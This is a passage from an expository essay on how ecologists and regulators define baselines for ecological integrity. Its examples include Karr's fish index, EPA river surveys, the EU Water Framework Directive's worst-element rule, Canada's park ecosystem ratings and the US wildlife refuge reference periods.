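Karr, an ecologist at the University of Illinois, published a way to do it the same year. The method, now called the Index of Biotic Integrity, scores a stream by its fish. *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* gives several reasons for choosing fish: they live in all but the most polluted waters, they eat many kinds of food, technicians can identify most of them on the bank, and the public cares about them.

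A crew uses nets or electric current to sample a representative stretch of stream, about 100 metres long if the stream is small. They count the fish of each species, leaving out those too young to catch reliably. A biologist then calculates twelve measurements, or metrics. Some describe which species live there, including how many kinds of darters, suckers and sunfish there are and whether any species sensitive to disturbance remain. Others describe feeding, because fish that eat almost anything tend to take over as a stream deteriorates and its insects disappear. The rest cover fish numbers, hybrids and visible disease.

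For each metric, the biologist compares the sample with what a similar stream should hold without human influence. A result close to expectation scores 5 points, one somewhat off scores 3, and one far off scores 1. The total, which ranges from 12 to 60, places the stream in a class from Very Poor to Excellent. A stream where repeated sampling finds no fish is classed separately as No Fish.

One of Karr's examples is Wertz Woods, a wooded stretch of a farm drain in Indiana that still had a natural channel when he sampled it in June 1975.

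| Metric | Found at Wertz Woods | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 9 | 5 |
| Individual fish | 122 | 5 |
| Darter species | 1 | 3 |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 | 1 |
| Sucker species | 1 | 3 |
| Intolerant species | 0 | 1 |
| Green sunfish, a very tolerant species | 0% | 5 |
| Hybrids | 0% | 5 |
| Omnivores | 16% | 5 |
| Insect-eating minnows | 66% | 5 |
| Top predators | 0% | 1 |
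| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% | 5 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

A score of 44 is at the top of Karr's Fair class (39 to 44). A similar stream nearby, in intensively farmed land, scored 32 (Poor). Jordan Creek in Illinois, with 18 species including four intolerant ones, scored 58 (Excellent). The order looks right, and the table shows that a lack of sunfish, intolerant species and predators kept Wertz Woods from scoring higher. This partly answers Suter's complaint that a single score conceals what is wrong.

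The expectations are much less visible than the counts. Wertz Woods earned full marks for its 9 species, while a headwater site on the Fox River system in Illinois earned only 3 points for 16 species. Both grades may be correct, since even undisturbed streams differ, but they depend on the biologist's knowledge of the two areas. Six of the twelve metrics, the counts of species and of individuals, depend on such expectations. Given the same fish, a biologist with higher expectations who marked Wertz Woods down one grade wherever possible on those six would have reached a total of 36, on the border of Poor. A more lenient biologist who gave full marks for the single darter species and the single sucker species would have reached 48, which is Good.

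Karr wrote that "a key problem in classification is defining the baseline". He called his assignment of 1, 3 and 5 points arbitrary, and he hesitated to publish class boundaries in case people accepted them uncritically.

Five years later, *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters* (Karr, Fausch and colleagues, 1986) made the comparison more explicit. It scored each metric against a relatively undisturbed site on a stream of similar size in the same region, and gave numerical limits for several metrics. For instance, a site scores 5 points if omnivores make up less than 20 per cent of individuals and 1 point if they make up more than 45 per cent. For species counts, biologists usually plot many sites by stream size, draw a line along the top of the points and divide the space beneath it into thirds. Two biologists with the same data should now reach similar scores. But the line is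 based on the richest streams sampled, and in a region of drained farmland these may have lost species long ago.

Karr and colleagues answer the charge that the fish index is subjective by arguing that every water standard involves judgement, including the tolerable level of a chemical. That is a fair defence of the index against its rivals. By 1986, agencies and researchers in about two dozen states and provinces had used the index, though its inventors noted that some had used it inappropriately.

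### Four meanings of reference condition

As the method spread, people compared streams with very different benchmarks and called all of them the reference condition. In 2006 the ecologist John Stoddard and colleagues separated four meanings of the term: minimally disturbed, historical, least disturbed and best attainable condition. Minimally disturbed condition changes little over time. Least disturbed condition is the state of the best remaining streams, so it varies with the region's land use. Best attainable condition is never better than the minimally disturbed state or worse than the least disturbed one.

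Stoddard and colleagues wanted to reserve the term "reference condition", when used without a qualifier, for naturalness, since that meaning is closest to the Clean Water Act's goal. Anyone using another standard would have to name it.

Naming the reference condition matters because the choice can decide whether a river passes. Suppose a survey finds 12 native fish species in a river, old records show that it once had 24, and the best rivers left in the district have 15. Against the historical condition the river scores 12/24, or 0.5. Against the least disturbed condition it scores 12/15, or 0.8. If the law requires 0.6, the river fails against the historical condition but passes against the least disturbed one. If the district's best rivers then fall to 12 species and the agency updates its reference, the river's score will rise to 1, although it still has only 12 species.

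### A scale that should not drift

Also in 2006, Susan Davies and Susan Jackson proposed a way to stop this drift. Their Biological Condition Gradient divides the range of conditions from natural to severely damaged into six levels, each with a written description. Level 1 is the natural condition. At level 2, nearly all native species are still present, with small changes in their numbers. By level 4, tolerant species have replaced some sensitive ones, but the ecosystem works much as before. By level 6, both its species and its functioning have changed severely. The descriptions draw on ten attributes, including rare native species, introduced species, the condition of individual animals and the connections between habitats.

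To apply the gradient, a panel of biologists examines lists of the animals found at many sites and assigns each list to a level, without being told how polluted the sites are. The panel then turns its reasoning into rules that others can follow. In a first test, 33 invertebrate specialists agreed on 81 per cent of their 54 assignments, and 11 fish specialists agreed on 74 per cent of their 58.

The levels do not depend on which streams survive. If the best river in a district is at level 3, the panel reports level 3, whereas that river would get the top score on an index scaled to the district's best sites. States can also compare results even if one samples fish and another samples insects.

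Biologists still have to know what level 1 looked like to use the gradient. Where no natural stream remains, the panel has to reconstruct level 1 from old records and from streams elsewhere, and panels in some states have found no sample they could confidently assign to it. Agreement among biologists doesn't solve this problem, because a whole panel can share a shifted baseline. *The importance of setting targets and reference conditions* (Borja, Dauer and Grémare, 2012) notes this risk for expert judgement in general. A written scale at least lets later biologists check what the first panel believed.

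### What the national survey compares rivers with

EPA's national figures use regional reference sites. In 2018 and 2019, EPA's *National Rivers and Streams Assessment* sampled 1,851 randomly chosen sites to represent about 1.5 million miles of river and stream. Judged by bottom-dwelling invertebrates, 28 per cent of the miles were in good condition and 47 per cent in poor condition. Judged by fish, 35 per cent were good, 49 per cent were fair or poor, and field crews could not assess the rest. EPA planned another survey for 2023 and 2024, but in August 2026 its website still presented the 2018–19 results as the latest.

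"Good" here means good relative to the less disturbed sites in the same region. Analysts screen sites for signs of disturbance, such as high chloride or extensive farmland nearby, and keep the less disturbed ones as references for each region. For nitrogen in the Coastal Plains, they had 65 such sites. A stream counts as good if its nitrogen is no higher than the 75th percentile of those sites, and as poor if it is above the 95th. About a quarter of the reference sites would therefore fall short of good themselves. EPA stated this standard in its 2013–14 survey, which rated streams against "the least-disturbed reference distribution".

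So the 28 per cent does not measure how much of the river network resembles its state before settlement. That share is probably lower, at least in regions where the reference sites are damaged. EPA did guard against drift in the scale by carrying over benchmarks from earlier surveys, after checking whether new data would improve them. This makes it easier to trust that the rise in the share of river miles with good fish communities, from 25 per cent in 2013–14 to 35 per cent in 2018–19, reflects a change in the rivers, though EPA cautions that it could still be natural variation.

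These grades have no legal force. Under the Clean Water Act, states set their own standards, so a stream EPA's survey rates as poor is not necessarily "impaired" under state law.

### Europe writes the reference into law

The Water Framework Directive gives such grades legal consequences. It sorts surface waters into five classes of ecological status, from high to bad, and required member states to bring theirs to good status by 2015, with extensions in most cases to 2027 at the latest. Waters have high status if their conditions are undisturbed or very nearly so, and good status if their plants and animals "deviate only slightly" from those expected in undisturbed conditions.

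Each country first divides its waters into types, because a mountain stream and a lowland river would differ even without people. It then sets reference values for each type and calculates an ecological quality ratio:

**EQR = observed value / reference value**

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the reference, and fixed boundaries divide that range into classes. If an indicator rises with pollution, the analyst first has to reverse its scale.

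Borja and colleagues explain that the official guidance accepts a site as "undisturbed" if human pressure has no more than very minor ecological effects, which Stoddard calls the minimally disturbed condition. Under a strict definition, Europe would have no reference sites, if only because people have changed the climate everywhere.

Borja and colleagues also scored the ways of setting a reference in coastal and estuarine waters. Out of 18 points, pristine or minimally affected sites got 17, expert judgement 16, models 13 and historical data 11. Historical data came last partly because "there is no objective criterion for the selection of the baseline year". The ranking favours convenience because its criteria include data needs, practicality and ease of explanation, so a method could score well without coming closest to the natural state.

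Their review of one widely used index of seabed animals gives better evidence that the choice matters. Across 32 cases, the index responded significantly to human pressure in 21, and in 5 the response was unclear. In two of the unclear cases, researchers had used the software's default reference, and in another two they had borrowed references that others had derived. The default takes the best values in the data under study, so an estuary that is equally damaged throughout will look healthy.

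Other European laws use other baselines. The Habitats Directive uses conditions in 1994, according to Borja and colleagues, while the law on marine waters sets environmental targets and treats people as part of the ecosystem. The Water Framework Directive itself sets a separate goal for canals, reservoirs and other heavily modified waters, called good ecological potential, which is close to Stoddard's best attainable condition. Karr makes a similar distinction in the United States, reserving integrity as a goal for places that people use lightly. For farmland and cities, he asks only that their use not degrade them or neighbouring areas.

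### Making "good" mean the same in every country

A government could meet its obligations more easily by setting a lenient boundary for good status. To prevent this, the directive requires intercalibration. Countries with similar waters, such as those around the Alps or the Baltic, form a group and pool their data. They translate each country's boundaries onto a common scale, usually with a shared index, and compare them. A country whose boundary is too lenient by more than about a quarter of a class must raise it. The European Commission publishes the agreed values as binding decisions, most recently in 2024.

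Intercalibration stops a country from quietly lowering its own standard. No rule prevents this in the invented district with 15 species. Intercalibration works less well against an error that all the countries share. If every country in a group takes its reference from lowland rivers that people straightened two centuries ago, their boundaries can agree closely and still be too low.

### When the worst element decides

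A river has several ecological quality ratios, because the directive requires separate assessments of invertebrates, fish, water plants and algae, along with supporting measurements such as oxygen and nutrients. The river's overall ecological status is that of its lowest-rated element, a rule known as "one out, all out". The Index of Biotic Integrity adds its scores together, so higher scores on other measures can offset the loss of a stream's predators.

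A hypothetical river scores 0.85 for invertebrates, 0.80 for algae, 0.75 for water plants and 0.45 for fish, in a country where good status begins at 0.60. The average is 0.71, which would be good, but the directive uses the lowest score, so the river is classed as moderate. The fish score is low because a weir keeps the fish out. The rule therefore directs attention to the weir, since cleaner water alone would not raise the river's status.

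The European Commission's February 2025 review put only 39.5 per cent of the EU's surface waters in good or high ecological status. Envirotec's *Just 14% of England's surface waters achieve good ecological status* (2026) reports a much lower share for England, which kept the directive's system after leaving the EU.

Critics say the worst-element rule makes these figures look worse than the rivers are, partly because each added element is another chance for error. Suppose a river is good on every element, but each assessment has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rating it below good. If the errors are independent, the river has a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of passing when four elements are assessed, and a 35 per cent chance when ten are. A country that monitors more elements can therefore report worse results, which gives countries that want better figures a reason to monitor fewer.

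The rule also hides progress. England's Environment Agency points to the River Roch, where phosphate went from poor in 2019 to good in 2025 after a permit required sewage works to remove more of it. Such an improvement changes a river's overall status only if phosphate alone had the lowest rating. An agency that wanted to maximize the number of rivers rated good would spend its money on those that narrowly fail on one element and neglect the worst rivers, even where the same money would do more for wildlife there.

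Defenders answer that the elements respond to different kinds of damage. Algae react quickly to nutrients and fish suffer from barriers, so an average would let success with one problem offset neglect of another. The statistical objection is serious, but better monitoring and published error rates would address much of it without allowing that offset. Countries can also report each element separately, as the Environment Agency does. In 2015, in a case about deepening the River Weser in Germany, the European Court of Justice held that a water body legally deteriorates when any one element drops a class, even if the overall class stays the same. Otherwise, a river that was already poor for fish could have lost its insects without legal consequence.

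Critics have a stronger case against the reference itself. A warmer river may never again support the fish of its undisturbed type, however well people manage it, and Borja and colleagues warn that global change could make comparison with data from 50 or 200 years ago impossible. The directive lets countries set less stringent objectives where good status is infeasible. This allows governments to admit honestly that a river will fall short, but it also lets them avoid expensive work. Distinguishing the two requires estimating what the river would be like in today's climate without the other pressures.

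### Changes in 2025 and 2026

San Francisco's sewage permit had forbidden discharges that contribute to a violation of water quality standards. In March 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that EPA cannot hold a permit holder responsible for the quality of the receiving water in this way, and must specify what the permit holder has to do. States can still use a fish index to judge a river, but if the score is low, the agency has to work out which discharge limits or practices would raise it before writing them into a permit. In November 2025, EPA and the Army proposed a narrower definition of the waters that the Act covers, which would leave the integrity clause unchanged but apply it to fewer streams and wetlands.

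The Chesapeake Bay programme, a partnership of federal and state governments, changed its target as well. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin's *Stream Health in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed 2018–2023* (2025) describes the successive targets, which the programme measures with an index of stream invertebrates. A 2009 federal order set a target of 70 per cent of sampled streams in fair condition or better by 2025. The 2014 agreement replaced this with improvement in 10 per cent of stream miles above a 2008 baseline. Under the 2025 revision, the goal is for at least 4,340 more miles to improve every six years, about 3 per cent of the total. A stream that goes from very poor to poor may count as improved, and the new goal does not specify the condition at which improvement can stop.

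In September 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add several drugs, pesticides and long-lasting industrial chemicals to the list of pollutants that countries must control. A river's chemical status, like its ecological status, is decided by its worst result, so a longer list can lower the river's grade even if the river hasn't changed. The deal also loosened the ban on deterioration. It allows, under certain conditions, short-term harm from some projects and the movement of already polluted water or sediment. In December 2025 the Commission announced plans to reopen the directive, citing delays in permits for mines that supply critical raw materials.

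## Parks and refuges: two statutory definitions in Canada and the United States

River laws mostly restrict people who discharge waste into water or dam it, but a park agency manages the land itself, so a legal duty to maintain integrity affects which animals it shoots, where it lights fires and whether anyone may build a road. Canada has had a statutory definition of ecological integrity since 2000. In the United States, a 1997 act requires the government to maintain the "biological integrity" of its wildlife refuges but does not define the term. The agency that runs the refuges once tried to define it by conditions between the years 800 and 1800.

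### Canada's definition, clause by clause

Ecological integrity first appeared in Canadian parks policy in 1979, according to legal scholar Shaun Fluker's *How Legal Design May Constrain the Power of Law*. Parliament added it to the parks statute several years later, but only as the first priority for zoning and visitor use. An advisory panel that the minister set up in 1998 thought this too narrow. Under the *Canada National Parks Act* (2000), maintaining or restoring ecological integrity is the minister's first priority in "all aspects of the management of parks". The Act's definition of ecological integrity has six parts.

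| Wording | Meaning for a park | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| "determined to be characteristic of its natural region" | A prairie park should resemble prairie | Who determines this, and from which period |
| "likely to persist" | The condition should last | For how long, and in what climate |
| "abiotic components" | Soil, water and ice count as well as living things | Which of them to measure |
| "composition and abundance of native species and biological communities" | The park should have the right species in the right numbers | How many is right |
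| "rates of change" | Forests should burn and regrow about as often as they normally would | What is normal |
| "supporting processes" | Grazing, predation and flooding should continue | How far managers may stand in for them |

The word "abundance" matters because a native species can be too common. Parks Canada has had moose shot in Cape Breton Highlands because they were eating young trees faster than the forest could regrow. If the definition covered only which species were present, the number of moose would not have counted against the park's ecological integrity.

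The first two parts of the definition, "characteristic" and "likely to persist", can conflict. Parks Canada monitors glaciers in two Arctic parks, where ice is certainly characteristic of the region, but the glaciers in both parks are declining and managers cannot stop them from melting. In a stable climate, managers can treat the two terms as describing the same condition, but in a warming park they may have to give up one of them.

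The definition contains no date and doesn't mention people. Fluker reports that most commentators equate integrity with an absence of human disturbance and tend to favour reserves with few or no people. The statute doesn't require that reading, since a condition that people helped to create could also be characteristic of a region. The Act leaves the numbers to each park's management plan. The plan must include integrity objectives and indicators, and the minister must review it at least every ten years.

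### What "first priority" meant for a winter road

In May 2001, three months after the Act came into force, the minister approved a winter road through Wood Buffalo National Park. The park covers nearly 45,000 square kilometres of northern Alberta and the Northwest Territories and has the world's largest free-roaming bison herd. The road would be 118 kilometres of compacted snow and ice, open for about four months a year. It would carry about 20 vehicles a day, mainly between small, very isolated Indigenous communities.

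The Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society, an environmental group, challenged the approval. It argued that bison would follow the road out of the park, where ranchers might shoot them, and that vehicles would bring in weeds. It also feared the cumulative effect of many small projects. The nearby town of Fort Smith had already proposed an all-season road, and the society expected the winter road to make that proposal harder to refuse, although the minister had said she would not approve an all-season road.

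The society lost at trial and again on appeal. In *Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society v. Canada (Minister of Canadian Heritage)* (2003), the Federal Court of Appeal reasoned that if integrity is the "first" priority, there must be others, so the minister could also consider the isolation of the people living in the park. The judges thought that a minister who answers to Parliament should weigh such interests. They would therefore overturn her decision only if it was "patently unreasonable", the most lenient test then available, and would not ask whether she had given ecology too little weight. The Supreme Court of Canada abolished that test in 2008, but this doesn't undermine the ruling, because the appeal judges added that the approval would also pass the stricter test of ordinary reasonableness.

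The minister had not mentioned integrity in her reasons. She had found the road unlikely to cause "significant adverse environmental effects", the test in a different statute. The society's lawyer argued that integrity was a higher standard but could not explain how, or by how much. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed that she should have referred to integrity, but it treated a failure to maintain integrity as one kind of significant adverse effect. This makes the first priority much weaker than it sounds. If every loss of integrity is a significant effect, a finding of no significant effects already rules out any loss of integrity, and the statutory definition adds nothing to an ordinary environmental assessment. The ruling also leaves the society's worry about many small projects unanswered, because each could be insignificant on its own.

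The case also depended on a baseline that received little argument. The road followed a route that builders had cleared in 1958 and abandoned in 1960. Although the bush had been growing back for forty years, the old clearing counted in the road's favour. Consultants reported that the road would require little clearing, and the court accepted that it was not "new" under a parks policy that barred new through routes for outside purposes. The road would change very little compared with the cleared strip of 1960, but it would remove trees that had grown back by 2001.

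The society's written argument did not specify how the park's integrity would suffer, which the judges considered a weakness. Data might have helped its case, but Parks Canada did not begin formal monitoring of integrity until 2008.

A challenge based on a treaty right overturned the approval of the road, which the first priority given to ecological integrity had not prevented. The government had approved a route through the reserve of the Mikisew Cree First Nation without consulting them, and after they protested it moved the route to the reserve's boundary, again without consultation. *Mikisew Cree First Nation v Canada* (2010), a summary of the case, puts the road corridor at about 23 square kilometres and describes the Mikisew's concern that losing hunting and trapping there would harm their way of life. A trial judge set the approval aside for inadequate consultation, and after further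 appeals the Supreme Court did the same in 2005.

### From the definition to a rating

Parks Canada now assesses between one and four ecosystems in each park, such as forest, wetland or tundra. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Ecological integrity of national parks* (2025) explains the method. For each ecosystem, staff choose a set of measures, which might include the size of an animal population, water quality or the spread of invasive plants. They compare each measure with a threshold, such as a "desirable size" for the population. Where they have no established threshold, they use an interim one based on how much the measure has varied in the past. Setting these thresholds therefore involves choosing a baseline, and it decides much of what the Act leaves open.

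Each measure scores 2 if it is good, 1 if fair and 0 if poor. If a third or more of the measures are poor, the whole ecosystem is rated poor. Otherwise, the rating is based on the average score. This is a compromise between the American fish index, which adds all the scores together, and the European rule, which bases the rating on the worst element.

Under this rule, a rating can depend on the number of measures. Suppose a forest has three measures, with good scores for songbirds and soil and a poor score for young trees. Because one of the three is poor, the forest is rated poor. If staff add a fourth measure and it comes out good, only a quarter are poor, the average is 1.5 out of 2, and the forest can no longer be rated poor, even though the young trees are no better off. In 2024 the parks had 525 measures for 119 ecosystems, or between four and five each on average, so one measure can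 often decide a rating.

This may help explain some abrupt changes in ratings. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Ecological integrity of national parks* rated the coastal ecosystem of Prince Edward Island National Park good and stable in the previous year's edition, and poor and declining a year later. Over the same period, the rating for the coast at Kejimkujik in Nova Scotia went from poor and declining to good and improving. Ratings can also change because monitoring methods change. At Point Pelee in Ontario, the wetlands' rating rose from fair to good after staff switched to sharper satellite or aerial imagery, which revealed small patches of open water that were not visible in the earlier images.

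The latest national results, published in October 2025, cover 43 parks. One of the ecosystems rated poor has no trend yet, so it appears only in the first column of figures.

| Condition in 2024 | Ecosystems | Declining | Stable | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 21 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Fair | 33 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| Good | 65 | 1 | 50 | 14 |
| **All** | **119** | **24** | **77** | **17** |

The government's headline figure is the share of ecosystems that are stable or improving. It fell from 89.6 per cent in 2016 to 79.7 per cent in 2024. Most of the fall had occurred by 2018, and the lowest figure was 78.6 per cent in 2022. The number of declining ecosystems doubled over the period, from 12 to 24. In 2024, both glacier ecosystems were declining, as were 5 of the 14 coastal ecosystems and 7 of the 32 forests.

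The headline figure of 79.7 per cent has a shifting baseline, because it compares each ecosystem with its own condition five years earlier. An ecosystem that collapsed a decade ago and has not changed since counts as stable. The figure includes 13 ecosystems that are stable but in poor condition, and without them it would be 69 per cent.

Parks Canada has now adopted a target that avoids this problem. Its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) calls for at least 92 per cent of ecosystems to be in good or fair condition by March 2030. In 2024 the share was 82 per cent, so if the number of ecosystems stays the same, 12 of the 21 poor ones have to improve. The quickest way to meet the target would be to work on ecosystems that are poor because of a single measure, or to give them an extra measure that is likely to come out good. There is no sign so far that anyone has added measures to improve the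 results, since the total rose by only two between 2023 and 2024. But Parks Canada chooses the measures and thresholds used to judge whether it meets the target, and it plans to cut spending by about C$25 million in 2026–27 and C$75 million in 2028–29, though it intends to look for savings mainly in internal services and visitor programmes.

### Burning grassland and felling spruce

Elk Island National Park in Alberta shows why leaving a park alone may not maintain its integrity. Its native grassland depends on fire and grazing. Without fire, shrubs and invasive plants can spread, and the grassland loses its characteristic plants. Parks Canada has reintroduced controlled fires and removed invasive species, and 670 hectares are now being restored. The grassland's rating went from poor and declining in 2023 to fair and improving in 2024.

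Environment and Climate Change Canada says the fires and removals helped restore the grassland. That is plausible, but the change in rating is weak evidence for it. The department cautions that restoration may take many years to produce measurable gains, so a higher rating after one year could mean that one measure happened to cross its threshold. The park's forests were rated fair and declining in both years.

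On Prince Edward Island, Parks Canada removed white spruce, a native tree it considered overabundant, and planted more than 29,000 trees and shrubs typical of the region's older mixed forest. The forest's rating rose from fair in 2023 to good in 2024. A university study of how climate change will affect the park's forest is meant to guide later work, which at least addresses the requirement that the condition be likely to persist.

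Both projects make a park less natural in the sense of freedom from human influence, as netting trout does in a New Zealand lake. Whether they make it more natural in the other sense depends on who was there before. In its 2025 report, the department added the exclusion of fire to its list of stresses on parks and gave the loss of Indigenous burning as one cause. If the loss of this burning is a stress, the baseline must include the people who did it.

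### A thousand-year reference period for American refuges

The United States has more than 570 national wildlife refuges, many of which were already damaged when the government acquired them. The National Wildlife Refuge System Improvement Act of 1997 requires the government to maintain their "biological integrity, diversity, and environmental health". Congress did not define these three terms, so the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the refuges, had to define them.

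The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's draft policy of October 2000 compared refuges with "natural conditions", meaning those between the years 800 and 1800. *Policy on Maintaining the Biological Integrity, Diversity, and Environmental Health* (2001) explains the reasoning behind the draft. Integrity and health imply that a place is not degraded, and nobody can judge degradation without a benchmark. Some people had suggested using a refuge's condition when the government acquired it, but the Service rejected this because even a marsh that was already ruined when acquired would then have counted as having full integrity.

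The Service wanted a period of about a thousand years so that plant communities would have gone through their full range of variation. For example, a forest that burns every 300 years might not burn in a given century but would burn about three times in a millennium. The period also included warm and cold extremes.

The Service started the period at AD 800 partly to prevent anyone from arguing for the plants and animals of the Pleistocene, the epoch of mammoths and ground sloths that ended about 11,700 years ago. It also said that nearly all of today's plant communities had formed by 800. It ended the period at 1800, between European settlement and the start of industry, because large and rapid changes to the land began around then.

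These are good reasons to set some limits, but not to choose 800 and 1800 in particular. A start date in the year 1 would also have excluded the mammoths. A single end date also fits a whole continent badly, since by 1800 Europeans had been farming in Virginia for almost two centuries but had barely reached Oregon. Both dates were reasonable choices from a wide range of possible dates, although the Service called them objective.

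The draft drew 106 comments, and 59 of them addressed the definition of natural conditions. Fourteen broadly supported it, all with qualifications or suggestions, and the other 45 raised concerns.

| Objection | The Service's reply |
|---|---|
| The law doesn't call for a reference period | Nobody can define or assess integrity without one |
| The dates are arbitrary, and the policy would manage for a "snapshot" | The choice had a scientific basis, and any stage a site passed through in those thousand years could qualify |
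| There are no quantitative data for the period | Ecological information always mixes numbers with description, such as which plant communities grew in an area |
| Today's altered landscapes cannot return to that state | The period was for comparison, and nobody had to recreate it |
| Many refuges serve artificial purposes, so the policy would consist of exceptions | Each refuge's legal purpose still comes first |
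| The policy ignores how people, especially Native Americans, shaped the land | The most natural and intact systems are those without extensive and intensive alteration |

The reply about snapshots is convincing, because a thousand-year range includes many different states. In the last reply, the Service avoided the commenters' point that people shaped the landscapes of 800 to 1800, and instead praised landscapes that people had not altered much.

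### "Historic conditions" and professional judgement

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service thought its critics had misunderstood the draft, but it dropped the dates. The final policy of January 2001 uses "historic conditions" as its reference, and managers decide what those were. The Service's current text, *Biological Integrity, Diversity, and Environmental Health* (2006), defines them as the conditions that the Service believes, "based on sound professional judgment", existed before substantial human changes to the landscape.

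Two competent managers could apply this definition to the same refuge and reach different targets. In a hypothetical Midwestern refuge, Indigenous people maintained open oak savanna by burning it until they were driven out in the 1750s. Trees then closed in, and farmers felled them in the 1850s. A manager who thinks the substantial change came with the farmers will aim for closed woodland, while one who thinks it came when the burning stopped will aim for savanna. A third might count the burning itself as a human change and look for an earlier baseline, possibly as far back as the mammoths. The dated version would have excluded the mammoths, as the year 800 was meant to do, but it would not have settled the choice between savanna and woodland, since both existed between 800 and 1800.

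The final policy also contains a second baseline, the existing level of integrity. A manager's first duty is to maintain that level, and restoration comes second, where it is feasible and serves the refuge's purpose. So although the Service measures integrity against historical conditions, a manager can meet the first duty by keeping a drained marsh from getting worse. In practice, this is close to the benchmark the Service had rejected, the condition of the land when the government acquired it.

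Managers may depart from historic conditions on one refuge to help wildlife elsewhere. In one of the policy's examples, a wetland used to flood only a few times a decade, and migrating birds went to other wetlands in the dry years. Farmers have since drained many of those, so managers may flood the remaining wetland more often and for longer than it flooded naturally. This makes the wetland less like it was in the past but helps preserve bird populations across a much larger region. The policy is sensible, but it means that a refuge's historical record is not enough to judge its manager by.

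### The 2024 proposal and its withdrawal

In February 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tried to adapt the policy to climate change. In *National Wildlife Refuge System; Biological Integrity, Diversity, and Environmental Health* (2024), it proposed that historical conditions might have to serve as "a reference point, rather than an end goal". Under the proposal, biological integrity would mean an ecosystem's capacity to support a full range of life and processes over time, with diversity, connectivity and resilience. A species that moved into a refuge on its own as the climate changed would count as native.

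The proposal also changed the ideal from the intact habitats and wildlife populations of historic conditions, which have the highest level of integrity under the existing policy, to diverse, self-sustaining ecosystems that are resilient to future conditions. The new ideal is much closer to Costanza's idea of ecosystem health and has the same weakness, because a community of introduced species can also be diverse and resilient. The proposal kept history as a reference and included separate rules on invasive species, which would have given managers some protection against this weakness. But it did not specify how far an ecosystem could move from its reference point before its integrity suffered.

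More than 200,000 people commented, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew the proposal in December 2024. Most comments supported its basic concepts, including the need to address climate change. The sharpest disagreements were over what people may do on refuges, particularly farming and killing predators, and many commenters worried about extra paperwork. The Service concluded that the necessary revisions would go too far beyond the proposal to adopt without starting again. The withdrawal left the historical baseline in place, but it doesn't show that the public wanted to keep it. In July 2026 the Service's online manual still carried the text as amended in 2006.

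### An exact date or an official's judgement

Commenters could object to the year 800 because it was stated openly. Since the Service removed the dates, refuge managers have decided which past to use, one refuge at a time, in planning documents that far fewer people read. With the dates in place, a critic could have used pollen from an old lake bed to show that a manager had misjudged which plants grew there in the year 1200. Now that the standard is "sound professional judgment", the critic has to show that the manager chose the wrong century, and the policy provides no test for that.

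Canada's Act also leaves the decision to officials, since it defines integrity as a condition that "is determined" without naming who determines it. The courts have been reluctant to second-guess the minister. However, Parks Canada turns its judgements into thresholds and publishes a rating for each ecosystem every year, so an outsider can notice when a wetland's rating improves only because a better camera was used. The American policy requires managers to compare present conditions with historic ones, but it has no common thresholds or ratings. This makes Canada's system easier to check, even though its law is no more exact about past conditions.

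The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service could probably have kept the dates if it had given better reasons for them and varied them by region, such as with a later end in Oregon than in Virginia. Four commenters suggested that it instead use the "historic range of variability" that the US Forest Service was using for national forests. The Fish and Wildlife Service replied that its approach rested on very similar science and went further only by naming the years. That was a fair reply, because nobody can calculate a range of past conditions without first deciding which years to include.

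## Dry forests of the American West: the historical range of variability as a target

Foresters wanted a target based on a range of past conditions, instead of a single date, because fire kept changing the forests. In the ponderosa pine forests of Arizona or eastern Oregon, fire used to burn the same ground several times in a person's lifetime, and a forest looked quite different one year after a fire than it did twenty years after. Keeping a forest in either state would mean suppressing the fires that produced both. The historical range of variability is the range of conditions an ecosystem passed through in a chosen past period, and a forest meets the target as long as it stays within that range. Two groups of scientists have disagreed for more than a decade about what the range was in dry western forests, and their answers differ enough to change how much forest the government should thin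 and burn.

### From one past state to a range

American park managers first worked from "vignettes" of naturalness, single scenes of how a place might once have looked. Landres, Morgan and Swanson (1999), in *Overview of the Use of Natural Variability Concepts in Managing Ecological Systems*, explain the case for using a range of conditions instead. Native species survived the conditions of past centuries, so a forest that stays roughly within those conditions will probably go on supporting them, including species that nobody has studied. Working within the limits of a site also costs less than working against them. And because fires and insect outbreaks shape a forest much as rain and temperature do, a target that leaves them out describes a forest that never existed. The argument from species survival assumes that the climate has stayed within its historical range, which is becoming less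 true.

Landres and colleagues define natural variability as conditions relatively unaffected by people, "within a period of time and geographical area appropriate to an expressed goal". They reject any standard period or area, and want managers to choose both to suit a goal and to state the value judgements behind the choice. This avoids the problem the Fish and Wildlife Service had with the years 800 and 1800, but two managers with different goals could then give the same forest different natural ranges.

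They also warn against describing a range only by its end points, because rare, extreme events set them. In an example from the Government of British Columbia, the gaps between fires at Lewis Ridge, a dry Douglas-fir forest, varied from 3 to 52 years between 1600 and 1880 and averaged 19. Burning every 2 years or every 80 would fall outside the range. So would a shift in the long-run average to 50 years, even though a single gap of 50 years would be normal. A manager who knew only the end points could claim that burning the ridge every 50 years matched its history. Burning every 19 years without exception would also be wrong, because it would remove the variation.

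### How ecologists reconstruct past forests

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fire scars in tree rings | The years of fires that trees survived | A fire that kills every tree leaves no scarred survivors |
| Tree ages, stumps and logs | When trees took root, and how many stood on a plot at a past date | Small trees that died early have rotted away |
| Pollen and charcoal in lake mud | Changes in vegetation and burning over thousands of years | Poor at placing or dating a single fire |
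| Land surveys and early timber inventories | The species, size and spacing of trees over large areas | One moment only, recorded for other purposes |
| Simulation | The spread of conditions over many centuries | The results depend on the fire rates that the modeller enters |

Fire scars are the most precise of these. A mild fire kills a strip of living tissue at the base of a tree, the tree grows over the wound, and a researcher can later count the rings to find the year. Combining scars from many trees is less straightforward. If a fire burns alternate halves of a forest every 10 years, each half burns every 20 years, but a researcher who pools scars from both halves will find a fire every 10 years.

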